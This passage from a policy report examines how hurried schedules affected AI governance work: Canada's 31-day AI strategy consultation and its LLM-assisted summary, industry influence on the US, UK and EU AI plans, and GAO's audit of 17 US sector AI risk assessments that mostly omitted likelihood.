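The ministry used four language models, one of them Cohere's, to turn the 32 reports into a summary for ministers, and human reviewers checked the results. ISED states that parts of its summary were "paraphrased or taken directly" from the output. Geist compared the summary with the reports and found that the government had understated disagreements. Some members wanted regulation soon and others warned that it would slow companies down, but the official summary presents trust as a settled goal. Geist also relied on AI summaries, so his method has the same weakness as the ministry's. However, BetaKit's reporter, who read all 348 pages, also found that the members agreed on the problems but often disagreed on the remedies.

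The ministry said its method had saved months, so the schedule probably affected the summary. But any damage came from condensing the advice too much, which is different from letting a company write it.

### The American plan and the company submissions

Industry's influence on the American plan of July 2025 is harder to trace, because the White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments and was free to reuse them without attribution.

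Dean Ball, a policy researcher, describes himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. He joined the White House science office in the spring of 2025 from the Mercatus Center, a think tank, rather than from a company. Of the three officials whom CSET names as authors, David Sacks had the closest ties to industry. He came from venture capital, and the White House gave him ethics waivers because he kept some of his investments.

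Several AI companies published their submissions, so anyone can compare them with the plan. Anthropic sent its proposals on 6 March 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed a week later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also responded.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of powerful AI models for national security risks | Anthropic | A close match: a center in the Commerce Department is to evaluate such models |
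| Relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperate with the federal government | OpenAI | A weaker measure: agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Faster permits for data centers and power supply, but no such target |
| Protection for training AI on copyrighted material | OpenAI and Google | Nothing |
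| Mandatory off-switches, and a moratorium on AI that could escape human control | Future of Life Institute | Nothing |

Of the four company proposals, one closely matches the plan, two partly match it and one failed. Anthropic said after the launch that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, though companies have an obvious reason to say so.

The matches look less impressive given what the government was already doing. The center in the Commerce Department had existed under another name since the Biden administration and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic was largely asking the new administration to keep it. President Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, before any submissions. Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month before OpenAI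 asked for relief from state laws. The companies may have influenced these positions earlier, through donations, meetings or former employees in government, but a comparison with the March submissions would not show that.

The failed proposal, on copyright, was arguably worth the most to the companies, since they face large lawsuits over their training data. The plan doesn't address copyright, but on the day of the launch Trump told his audience that an AI company could not be expected to pay for every article or book its system learned from. A count based only on the plan's text would miss this kind of influence.

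Civil society groups had the same formal right to comment. The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (2025), which calls itself "America's Black think tank", sent its submission on 14 March, a day before the window closed. The White House's plan runs counter to such a group's mission, since it has the government's standards agency remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The plan also left out the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute proposed, which would have been hard to reconcile with the order behind the plan.

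These five proposals are only illustrations. A proper test would have people score a random sample of company and civil society submissions against the plan without knowing who sent each one. Even so, the comparison suggests that the White House mostly accepted ideas that suited a policy it already had. It accepted more from companies than from their critics, as one would expect if companies shared the administration's goals. That is a form of industry influence, but overlap in ideas doesn't show that companies drafted the text. Showing that would require distinctive company wording in the plan, or a draft with a company's edits.

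The 180-day deadline doesn't explain much of this either, since more time would presumably not have changed the White House's goals.

### One adviser in Britain, independent chairs in the EU

In July 2024 the British government asked one person, the technology investor Matt Clifford, to write what became the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It published his 50 recommendations less than six months later, on 13 January 2025, and said the same day that it would take all of them forward. Like the American plan, this is a strategy for growth and adoption, not a risk assessment.

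Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, including many in AI. Critics objected that he was advising the government on an industry in which he had a financial stake. The government replied that he had declared his interests and that officials had arrangements for managing conflicts. This only partly answers the objection, because declaring an interest doesn't remove it. One of his recommendations was to reform the rules on using copyrighted works to train AI, a change that AI companies wanted and many musicians and publishers opposed.

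Readers of the British plan know whose investments to check because it names a single author, which is an advantage over a document by an unnamed team of officials. But having only one author makes the conflict of interest worse, because there are no co-authors to object.

The European Union took longer and chose independent experts to lead work on the code of practice that its AI law called for. The code sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can comply with the law, so it is only a rough comparison for a national assessment. The European Commission appointed the experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs, and they began work with nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. The law required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 283 days after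 work began.

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, still complained that the companies making the models had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings where they had little chance to speak. There was a case for the workshops, because the companies would be the ones following the voluntary code and they knew things about their models that nobody else did, but they also had the strongest interest in weakening the code.

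So independent authors and a longer schedule did not give everyone equal access, but they did make company influence easier to look for, because the chairs published three drafts. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks that they might consider. The drafts don't show who asked for the change, but critics could see it and object while the chairs could still reverse it. People who commented on the American plan, by contrast, saw no draft before the White House published the final version.

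## Consulting the public on a short schedule

AI risk assessors have seen only a small part of the harm that AI can do, and they usually learn about the rest through a public consultation. The consultation is one of the easiest steps to shorten, because few countries set a legal minimum length for consultations on a strategy or an assessment.

### What consultation adds

Aaronson and Moreno (2025) observe in *Lost in Translation* that officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who develop it or invest in it. These experts know the systems well but are often not the people the systems harm. A wheelchair user may be the first to notice that a self-driving car doesn't recognize wheelchairs, and a warehouse worker may know more than any engineer about being managed by software.

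Consultation also tests officials' assumptions. In October 2025 Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asked both the public and the task force how to build up AI champions. According to the summary ISED later published, many respondents questioned the premise and warned of an AI bubble. A ministry may reject such a warning, but it should hear it before spending the money.

The third benefit is legitimacy. People are more likely to accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. The public sector union CUPE told the Canadian government in November 2025 that consultations without broader representation "lack legitimacy".

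Consultations are better at gathering facts and reasons than at measuring how many people hold a view. Respondents choose themselves, so polls of a representative sample measure opinion better. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* relies on survey figures for public opinion, in which 36 percent of Canadians considered AI harmful to society and 34 percent considered it good. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI-written comments, explains that US law on rulemaking asks the public for "data, views, or arguments" and requires agencies to answer the significant ones, so a comment that contains a new fact can matter more than many that repeat a familiar opinion.

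### How long official guidance allows

British departments used to give people 12 weeks to respond to consultations. In 2012 the government suggested that they could allow as little as two weeks, which a parliamentary committee and others criticized as "unworkable", according to Local Government Lawyer. The government then stopped suggesting any length. The UK Government's *Consultation Principles 2018* says a consultation should last for "a proportionate amount of time", because a long one delays policy and a short one produces worse replies. It also says departments should not ask about issues on which they already have a final view. This advice is sensible, but without a minimum length, outsiders have no set standard to cite when a hurried department makes a consultation too short.

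The European Commission's guidelines provide for 12 weeks for a full public consultation and four weeks for a simpler "call for evidence". Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission used the four-week version to ask for views on its own lawmaking rules, including how it consults. The Commission proposed a reform that April. The reform's stated aims include faster legislation and a more competitive Europe, according to EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026). Civic Space Watch's *EU* (2026) reports civil society groups' concern that the reform's broad exemptions for "urgency" could justify skipping consultation altogether.

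In the United States, a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days of public comment for most proposed rules. The order does not cover strategies, and the government allowed 37 days for comments on its AI plan in 2025.

None of these standards applies to a Canadian AI strategy, but they suggest what experienced governments consider normal. A month is short by comparison, at half the American recommendation and little more than a third of the European one.

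### Canada's 31 days

ISED's public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025 and was the largest in the ministry's history. People could answer an online survey or email a submission in their own format. More than 11,300 people and organizations took part online, and ISED received close to 300 further letters and policy papers.

The survey had 26 questions under eight themes, and some required specialist knowledge. One question was how much "sovereign AI compute capacity" Canada would need, "and in what formats", which few members of the public could answer in a month or even a year. Ten questions covered AI adoption, commercialization and the growth of AI companies. Only about five dealt mainly with risk, three of them on safety and trust and two on security. No question covered the energy and water that AI uses, the jobs it might eliminate or the rights of artists whose work companies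 use to train it.

Officials did not ask about environmental damage, lost jobs or the unauthorized use of creative work, but ISED's summary shows that respondents raised concerns about all three. This is good evidence that even a hurried consultation can reveal harms that its questions do not cover.

The answers were probably not very thorough, however. ISED counted over 64,600 responses, so participants answered an average of 5.7 of the 26 questions. Some may have skipped subjects they knew nothing about, while others may have run out of time or patience. Each question received about 2,500 answers on average, far fewer than the headline figure of 11,300 participants suggests.

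Most participants (83 percent) answered as individuals, and the rest answered on behalf of organizations. Participants described themselves as "interested Canadians" (52 percent), business representatives (19 percent), academics or researchers (13 percent) or industry associations (3 percent). The published figures put members of civil society groups under "other" (almost 6 percent), along with software developers, artists and librarians.

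Respondents' most common sector was information technology and cybersecurity (35 percent), followed by professional and scientific services (20 percent), arts and entertainment (15 percent), academia (13 percent), and health care and small businesses (12 percent each). But only 1,860 participants gave a sector. The question asked about "your organization", and a similar number of participants answered for an organization, so the figures may largely leave out people who answered as individuals. The counts add up to 2,773, so participants could choose more than one sector.

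The only certain figure is that 645 people, less than 6 percent of all participants, chose technology. ISED's web page on the results gives the percentages without the small number they are based on. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), a law firm's client note, combines technology with professional services to get a "majority", but this may count some people twice because one person can tick both.

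The data on respondents' location and age are also incomplete, but they suggest that Quebec and young people were underrepresented. About 22 percent of Canadians live in Quebec, yet it accounted for only 7.6 percent of the 3,132 respondents who gave their organization's location. Of the 3,146 who gave their age, four were under 18. A separate project spent more time reaching young people. According to the *Gen(Z)AI online participation report*, it ran from November 2025 to April 2026 and included an online dialogue and forums in four cities where young people met experts. Although it took six months, it still ended before the government published its strategy.

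### The boycott and the rival consultation

Some of the groups that know most about AI's harms refused to take part. In October 2025 more than 150 organizations and individuals signed an open letter, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. About 40 of the signatories were organizations, including women's shelters, disability groups and both Canadian sections of Amnesty International. The signatories wanted ISED to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they considered biased towards business. They called the process a "pseudo-consultation" and announced their own consultation.

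Their complaint about the deadline is understandable. A company's policy department can answer a survey as part of its normal work. A charity may have to find someone to write the reply, consult its members and wait for its board to approve the text, while also running a shelter. Scassa makes a similar point about small businesses and people with full workloads at home.

The accusation that the government had already decided is harder to judge. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that many of the official conclusions echoed what Minister Evan Solomon and the prime minister had already advocated. That could mean the government was not listening, but many respondents may have agreed with it, and a survey organized around the government's priorities would tend to produce answers about those priorities.

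The digital rights group OpenMedia signed the letter but still responded to the consultation, despite the boycott. Its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission* draws on the group's own survey, in which almost 60 percent of respondents were more worried about AI's harms than excited about its benefits.

The rival People's Consultation opened on 21 January 2026, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). Its organizers accepted basic comments, expert submissions and reports of local discussions. They extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March, for a total of 61 days, and sent the results to the government a week later. In their covering letter, which a participant forwarded to a mailing list (Marita, 2026), the organizers reported that the open letter had 275 signatories by then. They gave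 both protest and "lack of capacity" as reasons these groups had been absent in October, so the short deadline explains only part of their absence.

Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the People's Consultation received 65 submissions, 12 of them from local discussions. Several raised job losses, and one group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. Others pointed to a recent school shooting in British Columbia, a case they could not have raised in October. After the shooting, it emerged that OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content without telling the police.

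Most of these subjects also appear in the official summary, so the October consultation did not miss whole categories of harm, though it may have missed specific harms. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for transparency about AI in immigration decisions, policing and national security. In its summary, ISED discusses immigration only as a way to recruit AI researchers. Some October respondents may have mentioned immigration decisions, and ISED may have left the point out when it condensed their answers.

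### How four language models sorted the answers

At a minute per answer, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read all 64,600, and ten people would need less than three. Sorting the answers into themes and checking each other's work would take much longer. ISED used AI instead, as it did for the task force's reports.

SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, first analyzed the keywords, topics and tone of the answers. ISED then had four language models clean up the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. The models were Claude Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini Flash from Google, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and Command A from Cohere. Staff also used the output when drafting the summary.

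According to ISED, people reviewed the work at several stages and made sure the pipeline sorted at least 90 percent of answers correctly. Outside research experts also advised on the method and suggested using the task force's reports to help find minority opinions.

A 90 percent success rate allows for up to 6,460 misfiled answers. Errors spread evenly would do little damage, since a theme with 10,000 answers would still have about 9,000. But the errors could fall mostly on unusual answers that fit none of the categories. If 2 percent of the answers, about 1,300, described a harm that nobody had anticipated, the pipeline could misfile every one of them and still have a success rate of 98 percent. The overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the pipeline preserved rare views, which may be the most valuable ones for a risk assessment.

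Other research suggests this is a real problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten policy questions and had 18 language models summarize them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. The study scored the summaries with another AI model, trained on human ratings, whose scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48, where 1 is perfect). It also tested summarizing rather than ISED's method of sorting first, so the result is a reason to check ISED's work but doesn't prove that the work was flawed.

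Outsiders lacked the information to do that check properly. Soon after the summary appeared, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, found in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED had not disclosed the prompts it gave the models, the criteria for its categories or how the reviewers had tested for errors. Nor had it explained why it needed four models, or identified which parts of the summary came directly from them. Most seriously, the summary did not indicate how common each view was. It included calls for strong regulation and calls to streamline regulation, but readers could not tell how many people had made each.

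Attard-Frost also raised privacy concerns. Respondents could not opt out of having their answers processed by the models, three of which came from American companies, and ISED did not say whether it had removed personal details first. Another part of the Canadian government had taken more care in a consultation on the government's own use of AI, held from April to October 2024. Officials removed the names of people and companies before using Microsoft Copilot, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

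ISED published the answers with respondents' names removed, and journalists then did some of the counting that ISED had not. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched the answers for lists of keywords and found words about AI's economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and words about its harms in 34.6 percent. Words about ethical harms appeared in 32 percent, environmental harms in 27 percent and productivity in 21 percent.

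These figures are rough, because counting keywords doesn't reveal what respondents thought. Someone who complained that ethics rules hold companies back might count as mentioning ethical harm, and respondents may have repeated the word "ethically" from one of the survey questions. Still, the count supports ISED's statement that respondents were divided, and it gives a sense of proportion that the summary lacks. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, a spokesperson referred it back to the summary and the data.

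The summary also becomes milder towards the end. Its section on safety and public trust reports demands for "strict regulation" and penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion still mentions strict liability laws, but it describes a "general consensus" in favor of transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, audits and education. Scassa called this a "rather convenient consensus", close to what the government probably wanted. Officials could have written the same conclusion without AI, but the description of the method may make readers less likely to suspect that a person chose to soften it.

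### Where the time went

The consultation covered 31 calendar days, or 30 days from the opening date to the closing date, which is how the table counts.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 1 October to 31 October 2025 | 30 | 12% |
| Sorting the answers and writing the summary | 31 October 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 94 | 38% |
| From the summary to the strategy | 2 February to 4 June 2026 | 122 | 50% |
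| Total | 1 October 2025 to 4 June 2026 | 246 | 100% |

The public had about an eighth of the time. Solomon first intended to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, which would have given the public about a third of the time. He later postponed it because, according to BetaKit, the government had to absorb more than 11,000 submissions. All of the extra time, at least 155 days, went to the government's part of the work. The task force's reports were also late, as Scassa points out, but the public got no extension.

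An extension would have been feasible. The open letter's signatories asked for a deadline of 2 February, the day the summary actually came out. If ISED had agreed and again taken 94 days to process the answers, it would have finished on 7 May, four weeks before the strategy was actually published. That is too little time to write a strategy from scratch, but officials could have drafted much of it while the answers came in. An extension to the end of November would have fit easily, leaving three months between the summary and the strategy. Ministers did not know in October how late the strategy would be, but they knew by the end of the year and could have reopened the consultation then.

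Even with AI, ISED took more than 13 weeks to publish responses. Under the UK principles, which The Consultation Institute quotes, a British department should do so within 12 weeks or explain why it cannot. ISED was not especially slow, since the Institute's page also describes a British consultation for which this step took 816 days. But a ministry that expects AI to save it months of reading can give the public some of that time to respond.

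ISED's next AI consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ran for 62 days, from 23 July to 23 September, and provided a discussion paper on five specific problems. ISED also told people in advance that it might use AI to process their replies. It did not explain the longer window, part of which fell in the summer holidays, but the length suggests that ISED could have allowed more than a month for the earlier consultation.

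### Why the number of replies does not measure breadth

A comparison of consultations on AI shows that the number of replies is weak evidence of how widely a government consulted, though governments like to cite it as proof.

| Consultation | Dates | Days open | Replies | What people responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 64 | 510 | Discussion paper |
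| United States, open AI models | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | 30 | 326 | List of questions |
| United States, AI Action Plan | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | 37 | over 10,000 | List of topics |
| Canada, national strategy | 1 October to 31 October 2025 | 30 | over 11,300 | Survey of 26 questions |
| South Korea, AI action plan | mid-December 2025 to early January 2026 | about 20 | not counted | Full draft |
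| Canada, People's Consultation | 21 January to 23 March 2026 | 61 | 65 | Guides and optional questions |

The American consultation of 2024 and the Canadian one of 2025 were open for the same length of time, but Canada received about 35 times as many replies. Australia's was open for twice as long as either and received 510. The length of a consultation therefore doesn't determine how many replies it receives. Publicity and the subject probably matter more. Canada's consultation was about a national strategy, which affects everyone, while the American one was about the release of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves.

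The number of replies doesn't show who sent them either. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the replies in three countries by type of respondent. Of the 326 American replies, 241 came from individuals and only 17 from nonprofits. Australia published 447 of its 510 submissions, of which 161 came from individuals and 65 from nonprofits. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables, which are not counted as submissions. Colombia received 73 replies to its consultation on an AI roadmap, 42 of them from academics and three from civil society organizations. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments advertised widely or heard from a diverse cross-section of its people.

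Replies also differ in how many people they represent. OpenMedia's submission reported the views of everyone who had answered its survey, and a union may write on behalf of hundreds of thousands of members. But a campaign can get thousands of people to send the same paragraph separately.

Giving people a draft to comment on may matter as much as the number of days they have. South Korea allowed only about three weeks, over the New Year holiday, but people could read a full draft of the action plan and object to particular measures. Canadians had more time but no draft, so they had to guess what the government intended. Nigeria did not hold an open consultation at first. In April 2024 it brought about 120 experts to Abuja for a four-day workshop to draft its national AI strategy, and it published the draft that August. Four days of discussion can test an idea more thoroughly than a survey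 of thousands, but invited experts overlook much the same things as the officials who chose them.

AI will make the number of comments even less informative, because anyone can now produce a long and competent comment in seconds. *DOCKET* compared AI-written comments on proposed US rules with real ones. When the researchers told five language models to write as a labor union, four of them made three to six times as many claims as real commenters did. The comments still relied on the same procedural and economic arguments, and the instruction changed how closely OpenAI's models agreed with real labor commenters by a few percentage points at most. A hurried ministry therefore could not fill a gap in its consultation by asking a model what the missing group would have said. It would do better to list, before the consultation opens, the groups that AI is likely to affect, then check halfway through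 which have not replied and telephone them.

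## Analysing risk in 90 days, and what seventeen US assessments left out

After consulting outsiders, assessors have to work out how likely and how severe each harm is. Nine US agencies wrote 17 sector assessments between October 2023 and January 2024. These are the best evidence on how a short schedule affects this work, because GAO later checked all of them against the same checklist.

### How the agencies spent the 90 days

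President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 described the task in one sentence. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's document service, agencies had to assess "potential risks related to the use of AI" in their sectors, including ways AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They also had to consider how to reduce those vulnerabilities. The sentence doesn't mention likelihood or require agencies to rank the risks, so an agency could comply by submitting a list.

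The order also required a new assessment at least once a year. This is a good argument for the short deadline, because a rough first version does less harm if a better one follows within a year.

The agencies had other work in the same months. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), led nine of the 17 assessments and coordinated the rest. The same order gave DHS 180 days to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and to finish a pilot project on using AI to find software flaws. The Treasury had to assess financial services and, within 150 days, publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks.

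The agencies received their instructions late. CISA held a workshop for them on 6 November, a week into the 90-day period, and sent its guidance on categories of risk in December. GAO dates the template, a standard form for the assessments, to November in one passage and December in another.

The agencies consulted industry despite the short deadline. Each sector has at least one coordinating council, a private body that represents owners, operators and trade associations. In response to a GAO questionnaire, 17 of the 18 councils said the agencies had asked for their views on AI risks. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes CISA thanking companies for their feedback "particularly in light of the quick timelines". A few days later, *Telecom sector leader sees strong collaboration in CISA work* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that CISA had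 relied on long-standing relationships with industry groups. Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom praised CISA's openness.

This fits the suspicion that hurried officials consult people they already know, and GAO's audit mentions no consultation with the wider public. But officials who want to know how power companies use AI should probably start by asking those companies, even when they have plenty of time.

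### How GAO scored the assessments

GAO based its list of six activities on federal guidance, including the government standards agency's 2012 guide to risk assessment and 2023 framework for AI risk. It then checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, including some at DHS.

Each activity has one or more elements. Identifying risks, for example, has four: the threat, the vulnerability, the likelihood and the severity. An assessment "fully addressed" an activity if it covered every element, "partially addressed" it if it covered only some, and did "not address" it if it covered none.

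This rule has two limits. It records only whether an element is present, so even a wild guess at likelihood would have counted. It also holds the agencies to a higher standard than Biden's order did. That is only a little unfair, because the 2012 guide had been public for eleven years and estimating likelihood is a basic part of risk assessment.

The table groups the six activities into three that mainly describe and three that analyze. The grouping and the subtotals are not GAO's.

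| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying remedies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| **Descriptive activities, total** | **48 of 51** | **2** | **1** |
| Identifying risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Matching remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |
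| **Analytic activities, total** | **0 of 51** | **23** | **28** |

The agencies did well at explaining their methods, listing where their sectors used AI or might use it, and collecting sensible precautions such as testing systems before use and keeping a backup. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the assessments, from detecting irregular heartbeats to forecasting sales, but no agency rated the level of risk for any of them.

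The zero in the analytic half makes the assessments look somewhat worse than they were. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and severity, but nearly all left out likelihood. That one omission kept them from getting full marks on two activities, because nobody can work out a level of risk without it. GAO also gave no partial marks for the level of risk, so an assessment that described severity got no credit for having half of what it needed.

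The failure to match remedies to risks is a separate fault. GAO thinks the missing risk levels contributed to it, but an agency can tell which remedy addresses a risk without knowing the level of that risk. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable but named none. Another listed remedies for attacks that use AI without linking them to the attacks it had described.

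GAO did not reveal which finding applied to which sector, because the assessments contain sensitive information, but it did publish each sector's totals. Fourteen of the 17 assessments fully addressed three activities. The other three, on financial services, water and government facilities, fully addressed two. The totals imply that the government facilities assessment documented its method and listed uses of AI, but identified neither risks nor remedies.

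One assessment, which GAO does not name, did estimate likelihood. It must have lacked one of the other three elements, since GAO rated no assessment as fully identifying risks. Still, it shows that an agency could estimate likelihood within 90 days and without a template that called for it.

### What a minister cannot learn without likelihoods

Suppose a country has a district heating sector, which pipes hot water from central boilers to homes, and an agency assesses the sector's AI risks the way most of the American agencies did. The agency describes three risks, one from each of CISA's categories, and gives a severity and a remedy for each. All the figures in this example are invented.

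| Risk | Category | Cost if it happens | Remedy | Price of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers tamper with the software that forecasts demand | Attack on an AI system | $40 million | Manual backup controls | $6 million |
| The software misjudges an unusual cold spell | Failure in design | $2 million | Tests on old weather records | $1 million |
| A caller with a cloned voice tricks staff into revealing passwords | Attack using AI | $5 million | Staff training | $3 million |

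The minister has $6 million to spend, enough for either the backup controls or both of the other remedies. We assume for simplicity that each remedy removes its risk completely. Given only this table, most ministers would buy the backup controls, because $40 million is by far the largest loss.

Suppose the agency had added likelihoods. The software misjudges a cold spell every other year and the password trick works one year in five, and each costs an average of $1 million a year. If hackers succeed one year in a hundred, the average loss is only $400,000 a year, and the minister should buy the two cheaper remedies and leave the rest of the budget unspent. If they succeed one year in ten, the average loss is $4 million a year, and the backup controls are the better purchase.

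The right decision therefore depends on how often hackers succeed, a number the assessment doesn't include. The minister doesn't need a precise figure, because the two options prevent equal losses when hackers succeed one year in twenty. If an expert is certain only that they succeed less often than that, the minister can already choose. Rough likelihoods are often enough to choose between remedies, and officials can collect them in 90 days.

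The example also makes the real assessments look better than they were, because each row pairs a risk with its remedy, and ten of the 17 assessments had no such pairing. A minister given the three risks and three remedies in separate lists might approve staff training thinking it protected the forecasting software.

### Whether the deadline was to blame

GAO's Dave Hinchman, who led the audit, sympathized with the agencies' complaint about the 90-day deadline. In the podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024), he said this was "not a lot of time", especially for a technology whose uses many people were still trying to understand. Officials have an obvious motive for blaming a deadline that someone else set, but they may still be right.

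Lack of time does not easily explain why the gaps follow CISA's template so closely. The template had sections for the method, the uses of AI and the risks, and the remedies, but it did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how remedies matched risks. Most agencies said they had followed it, and they completed almost everything it covered but almost nothing it left out. If they had simply run out of time, the results should have been more uneven, with well-staffed agencies finishing more of the analysis and others leaving even the descriptive parts half done.

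CISA's own assessments provide another small test of whether time was the main problem. If it was, CISA's work should have been among the weakest, because it had nine assessments to write and was also preparing guidance for everyone else. All nine fully addressed three activities. The three assessments with lower scores came from the Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration, which each had only one sector (the General Services Administration shared its sector with a unit of DHS). This isn't conclusive, since CISA knew the template best and could reuse text from one sector in another. However, none of CISA's nine assessments fully completed any of the analysis, even though CISA wrote the template.

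The deadline could still be to blame, because the template may have been rushed too. CISA had to produce it within the same 90 days, and both the template and the guidance on risk categories were labeled "version 1.0". With another three months, someone might have noticed that the template had no place to record likelihood.

DHS's later work counts against that reply. CISA issued a revised template in August 2024, nine to ten months after Biden's order. According to GAO, it was much better, covering specific threats and vulnerabilities, matching remedies to particular uses of AI, and suggesting percentages or rankings for measuring risk. But it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024 DHS published a framework on who should do what to keep AI in infrastructure safe, and CISA officials told GAO that this dealt with severity but not likelihood. So more than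 a year after the order, DHS had fixed the unmatched remedies but not the incomplete coverage of likelihood and the level of risk.

Likelihood was probably so hard to estimate because the data were poor, as most of the agencies complained. CISA officials said that they had therefore concentrated on identifying uses of AI and their risks, and that historical data might remain scarce. In 2023, nobody had records of AI in pumping stations comparable to the decades of maintenance records that engineers can use to estimate how often a pump fails.

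An assessor who lacks the data for a precise estimate can still give a wide range, a ranking, or a plain statement that the likelihood is unknown and why. Each gives a minister more information than omitting the likelihood, and none takes long to write. Leaving out a percentage has some merit, since a minister may mistake an official's guess for a measurement. But although the shortage of data would have made any estimates rough, it doesn't explain why 16 of the 17 assessments had none.

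The template probably explains which parts were missing, and the deadline helps explain why so few agencies went beyond the template. If CISA had included a likelihood column in the first template, most agencies would probably have filled it in within the 90 days, though many entries would have been weak. It is impossible to tell from this audit how much the deadline contributed, because all 17 assessments had the same time limit and GAO had no slower group to compare them with.

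Even the second round would not have isolated the effect of more time, because the agencies would also have had a better template and a year's experience. The details could still have hinted at which change mattered most. If the agencies had started matching remedies to risks, as the new template required, but still left out likelihood, the template would have looked like the main cause. If they had supplied likelihoods without full instructions, the extra time or experience would have looked more important.

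### What became of the second round

The hurried first round had some use. CISA analyzed the assessments for patterns across sectors, and DHS used that analysis in its safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, which DHS published on 26 April 2024, just inside the order's 180-day limit. The assessments showed, for instance, that companies mostly used AI for work they had already partly automated and expected to apply it to more complex work later. That finding was useful in early 2024 and did not require estimates of likelihood.

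Later annual rounds were supposed to fill the gaps left by the first. GAO's December 2024 audit made a single recommendation, that DHS quickly complete its guidance and share it with all the agencies. DHS agreed, and in a letter of 2 December it promised guidance that would include "consequence and likelihood scoring", which it estimated it would finish by 31 March 2025. But the second round of assessments was due by the end of January, two months earlier. DHS said it would discuss the new approach with the agencies before they submitted, so some of them might have used it in time. Even so, the agencies were again going to start without complete instructions, despite more than eight months to prepare.

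President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later, in an order available on GovInfo, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

It is unclear whether any agency submitted a second assessment. GAO mentions none in its July 2026 update on the recommendation, and there is no public sign that the round was completed. Some agencies had probably written most of a draft by 20 January, but after that no order required them to submit it.

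In March 2025 Trump issued another order that delayed the assessments further. It called for a review of federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure, including the 2024 memorandum that sets out how agencies protect each sector. JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* gives the time limit for the infrastructure review as 180 days, which made the deadline 15 September 2025. DHS told GAO that it cannot develop any sector risk assessments until the review of the memorandum is complete, and it was still waiting in July 2026, at least nine months after the deadline.

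GAO therefore still lists its recommendation as open. DHS now expects to carry it out by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first planned and 41 months after Biden gave the agencies 90 days. Because of this delay, the agencies have missed two annual rounds in which they could have improved their assessments. The 90-day limit may well have weakened the first assessments, but it did not cause the delay.

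Restarting the work may also be harder than continuing it would have been. The agencies had relied on industry for information. In 2025, the Trump administration eliminated the framework for cooperation with infrastructure companies, over the objections of experts and operators. DHS proposed a replacement only in July 2026, as Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*.

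The White House's March 2025 order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, created one possible substitute by calling for a National Risk Register within 240 days. Such registers usually rank dangers by likelihood and severity, which the sector assessments failed to do. But the register would need to cover AI in some detail before it could help an official choose between protecting a water plant's control system and protecting a bank's fraud detection.

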